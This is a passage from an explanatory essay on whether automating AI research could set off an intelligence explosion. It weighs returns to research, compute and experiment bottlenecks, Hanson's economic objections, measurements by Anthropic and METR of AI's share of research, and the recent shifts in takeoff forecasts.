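| 10 | About 1,000 times | 26 months | 5 years | 17 years |
| 20 | About a million times | 29 months | 10 years | 194 years |

The three cases look similar at the start. Three doublings take 15 months at r = 1.5 and 23 months at r = 0.75, and a lucky discovery or a delayed data centre could easily hide that difference. So people might not be able to tell which case they were in during the first year or two of a takeoff.

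At r = 1.5, the formula also produces infinitely many doublings in just over 29 months, which is impossible. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the economic models leave out the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He proves that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time.

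In the table, the twentieth doubling at r = 1.5 takes about two days. If every doubling required a new training run of at least three months, the first four doublings would take about 18 months and the other sixteen would take four years, for a total of five and a half years instead of 29 months. With one-month training runs, the total would be about three years. Developers might avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by getting several doublings from one run.

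### What the returns to research are

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that the feedback from AI doing AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a middle estimate for r of about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. The six doublings would take a little over two years if r is 1.2, 14 months if it is 3.6, and about 140 years if it is 0.4.

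More recent estimates appear in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), whose authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90 per cent ranges are wide, and two of them extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38.

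Chan and colleagues calculate how fast AI progress would accelerate after full automation. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than today.

Their calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times faster, the average for the three areas. This seems optimistic, and Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. With the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months if doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace, and about 32 months if it raised the pace by 60 per cent. The general conclusion still holds with these changes, but only if r stays above 1.

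The historical data may make r look too high. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements work only on very large computers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the hardware. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

The model also treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, an increase in ability would speed up research more than the model predicts.

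### How many doublings lead past von Neumann

The model measures how efficiently software uses computers, not how well it thinks, so nobody knows how many doublings in efficiency separate human-level AI from a super-von-Neumann. If the upper limit on intelligence is just above human ability, no number of doublings would produce one.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made one of the few attempts at a conversion. He imagines 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. He estimates that after a millionfold gain in efficiency, there might be 30 million systems, each thinking 120 times faster than a person. Each would also surpass the best human expert at AI research by about three times the gap between that expert and the median one.

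The AI Futures Project requires a lead of only twice that gap for a superintelligent AI researcher, so these systems would qualify. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings, which would take between 29 months and 194 years according to the table. Greenblatt's figures are guesses, and they apply only to AI research, so they don't show how good the systems would be at physics or diplomacy.

Another possible conversion uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from past models that the score rises by 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of about 2.7, and assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. A doubling of efficiency would then add 4.5 points, and 20 doublings would add 90, which is between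 five and six times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. But nobody can say where von Neumann would fall on this index, so the conversion still does not show how many points a mind above his would require.

In 2025 Forethought's researchers also guessed that software could improve by another 6 to 16 powers of ten, or about 20 to 53 doublings, before it reached its limits. They gave a chance of about 60 per cent that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that they would compress more than ten years into one. Tom Davidson, who led the work, calls the estimates of the limits especially speculative. He made them by asking various people how much more efficient than a brain software could become.

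### When researchers outnumber the experiments

AI systems that do research need computing power for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. In 2024, final training runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went on experiments. If every useful experiment had to be 1 per cent of the size of a final training run, the company could run about 900 experiments for each final run. A million AI researchers would have to share those 900, so adding a second million would achieve little.

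Extra efficiency would not necessarily help, because it makes the final training run cheaper or more powerful to the same degree as the experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. It is unknown whether they do. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and better researchers might learn to do this more reliably.

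Some improvements may also be useless without a larger training run. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and T is the computing power available for training. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Doubling A to 20 leaves C at 100, because min(20, 10) is still 10. If T also doubles, C rises to 400. In this example, a company with brilliant AI researchers and a fixed number of computers would soon stop making progress.

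Other parts of the work can limit progress in the same way that waiting for experiments limits a sped-up Einstein. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which rapid gains in the easier parts of the research end when the harder parts limit further progress.

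AI might also get much better at AI research without getting much better at other things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. They think acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term because the results are easier to check. An intelligence explosion of this kind might produce superhuman mathematicians and programmers whose political judgement is ordinary, and who therefore would not be super-von-Neumanns.

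### Whether one system could outgrow the economy

Hanson has argued since a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that no single AI system is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. He thinks most progress comes from many small improvements that different people and firms make and then sell or copy. To get ahead, a company that relied on its own AI would have to find such improvements faster than everyone else combined, and its competitors would be using AI too.

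Hanson thinks very fast growth is possible. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industrialisation. The first change made growth about 280 times faster, and the second about 60 times. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. He expects the whole economy to share in that growth. Two past jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third, but they show that growth can speed up suddenly without a single mind causing it.

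His objection is weaker if one company can run an enormous number of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used an average of 500,000 tokens on AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, though the paper's range is 2 million to 200 million. The world had about 9 million full-time researchers in all subjects in 2018, according to UNESCO.

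This calculation measures how much the systems write, not what they achieve. It would apply only if future AI could do a top expert's work at the running cost of today's models. And 20 million copies of one model might all overlook an improvement that a rival company found.

Hanson's argument is strongest for chips, power stations and factories, which no AI company makes by itself. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in another Forethought paper, distinguish three feedback loops: one in software, a second that also includes chip technology, and a third that includes chip production. Software can improve within days, but designing a new chip and building a factory for it takes years.

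Even if software alone could not sustain an intelligence explosion, software and the slower loops together could. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more computers, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress accelerates if the combined strength of all the loops is above 1, so a software loop of 0.7 and an economic loop of 0.4 would be enough together. This kind of takeoff would be much closer to Hanson's picture, because it would move at the speed of construction and involve many companies.

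### What AI companies have measured

Anthropic has published some of the most direct evidence on how much AI research AI already does. According to Chan and colleagues, the company says that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The second measure deserves some caution because it relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

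AI's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps people with the rest, or smaller if AI took over the easiest tasks. The difference between share and speed may explain why Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress, even though AI was doing so much of the work.

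A later outside estimate was higher. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, so the two findings may not conflict. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which they convert into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone.

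A doubling of speed does not show that the acceleration can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster even if companies add no more people or computers. They calculate that, with r equal to 1, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for this to happen.

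They then compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to programmers was still close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

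In Yudkowsky's terms, 9 per cent against a threshold of 15 gives a k of about 0.6. Each improvement leads to another about 0.6 times as large, so together they total about two and a half times the first. AI could therefore make progress much faster for as long as companies kept adding people and computers, without starting a chain reaction.

This conclusion depends on r. If r were 1.9, the highest central estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent and the loop would already be self-sustaining. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may contribute more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows how much the company values such work, but it doesn't measure how much research progress resulted.

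AI has done less well in direct tests of its ability to improve AI. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, which is about five doublings. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then let six AI models try to improve a highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. This test is harder than ordinary research because people had already found the easy improvements, but a self-improving system would eventually face the same problem.

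AI may be getting better at judgement too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is easier than planning a whole project, and AI planned badly in Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended research tests.

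### How quickly the forecasts have moved

一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that in December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model gave May 2031 as a typical date for the full automation of coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. That gap of just over three years begins before AI can do everything a capable professional can, so the time from human-level AI to superintelligence would be shorter. These dates were several years later than those in the group's previous model, partly because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

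In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the group's dates again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moving them only slightly earlier. They had begun to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers, which they preferred to extrapolating from the length of task that AI can complete. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, then gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world working without AI.

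By November, after METR's estimate, all of them thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They calculated that the speedup in progress from AI was five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, the fast-takeoff scenario the group published in 2025.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. In August 2025, AI experts gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8 per cent. A year later, METR's range for Anthropic already included a threefold acceleration, although its best guess was lower. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. He now expects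 very rapid progress very soon.

The forecasts changed by several years within a few months, which suggests that they depend heavily on a few uncertain measurements. Even if a superhuman AI researcher were built in 2027, the length of the rest of the takeoff would still be uncertain. AI would then be in charge of the research, as in the last two rows of the first table, but progress could speed up or slow down depending on r and the supply of computers.

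The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. He worries that some people now expect full superintelligence in 2027 instead of treating it as one possibility, and advises them to prepare for a slower takeoff as well.
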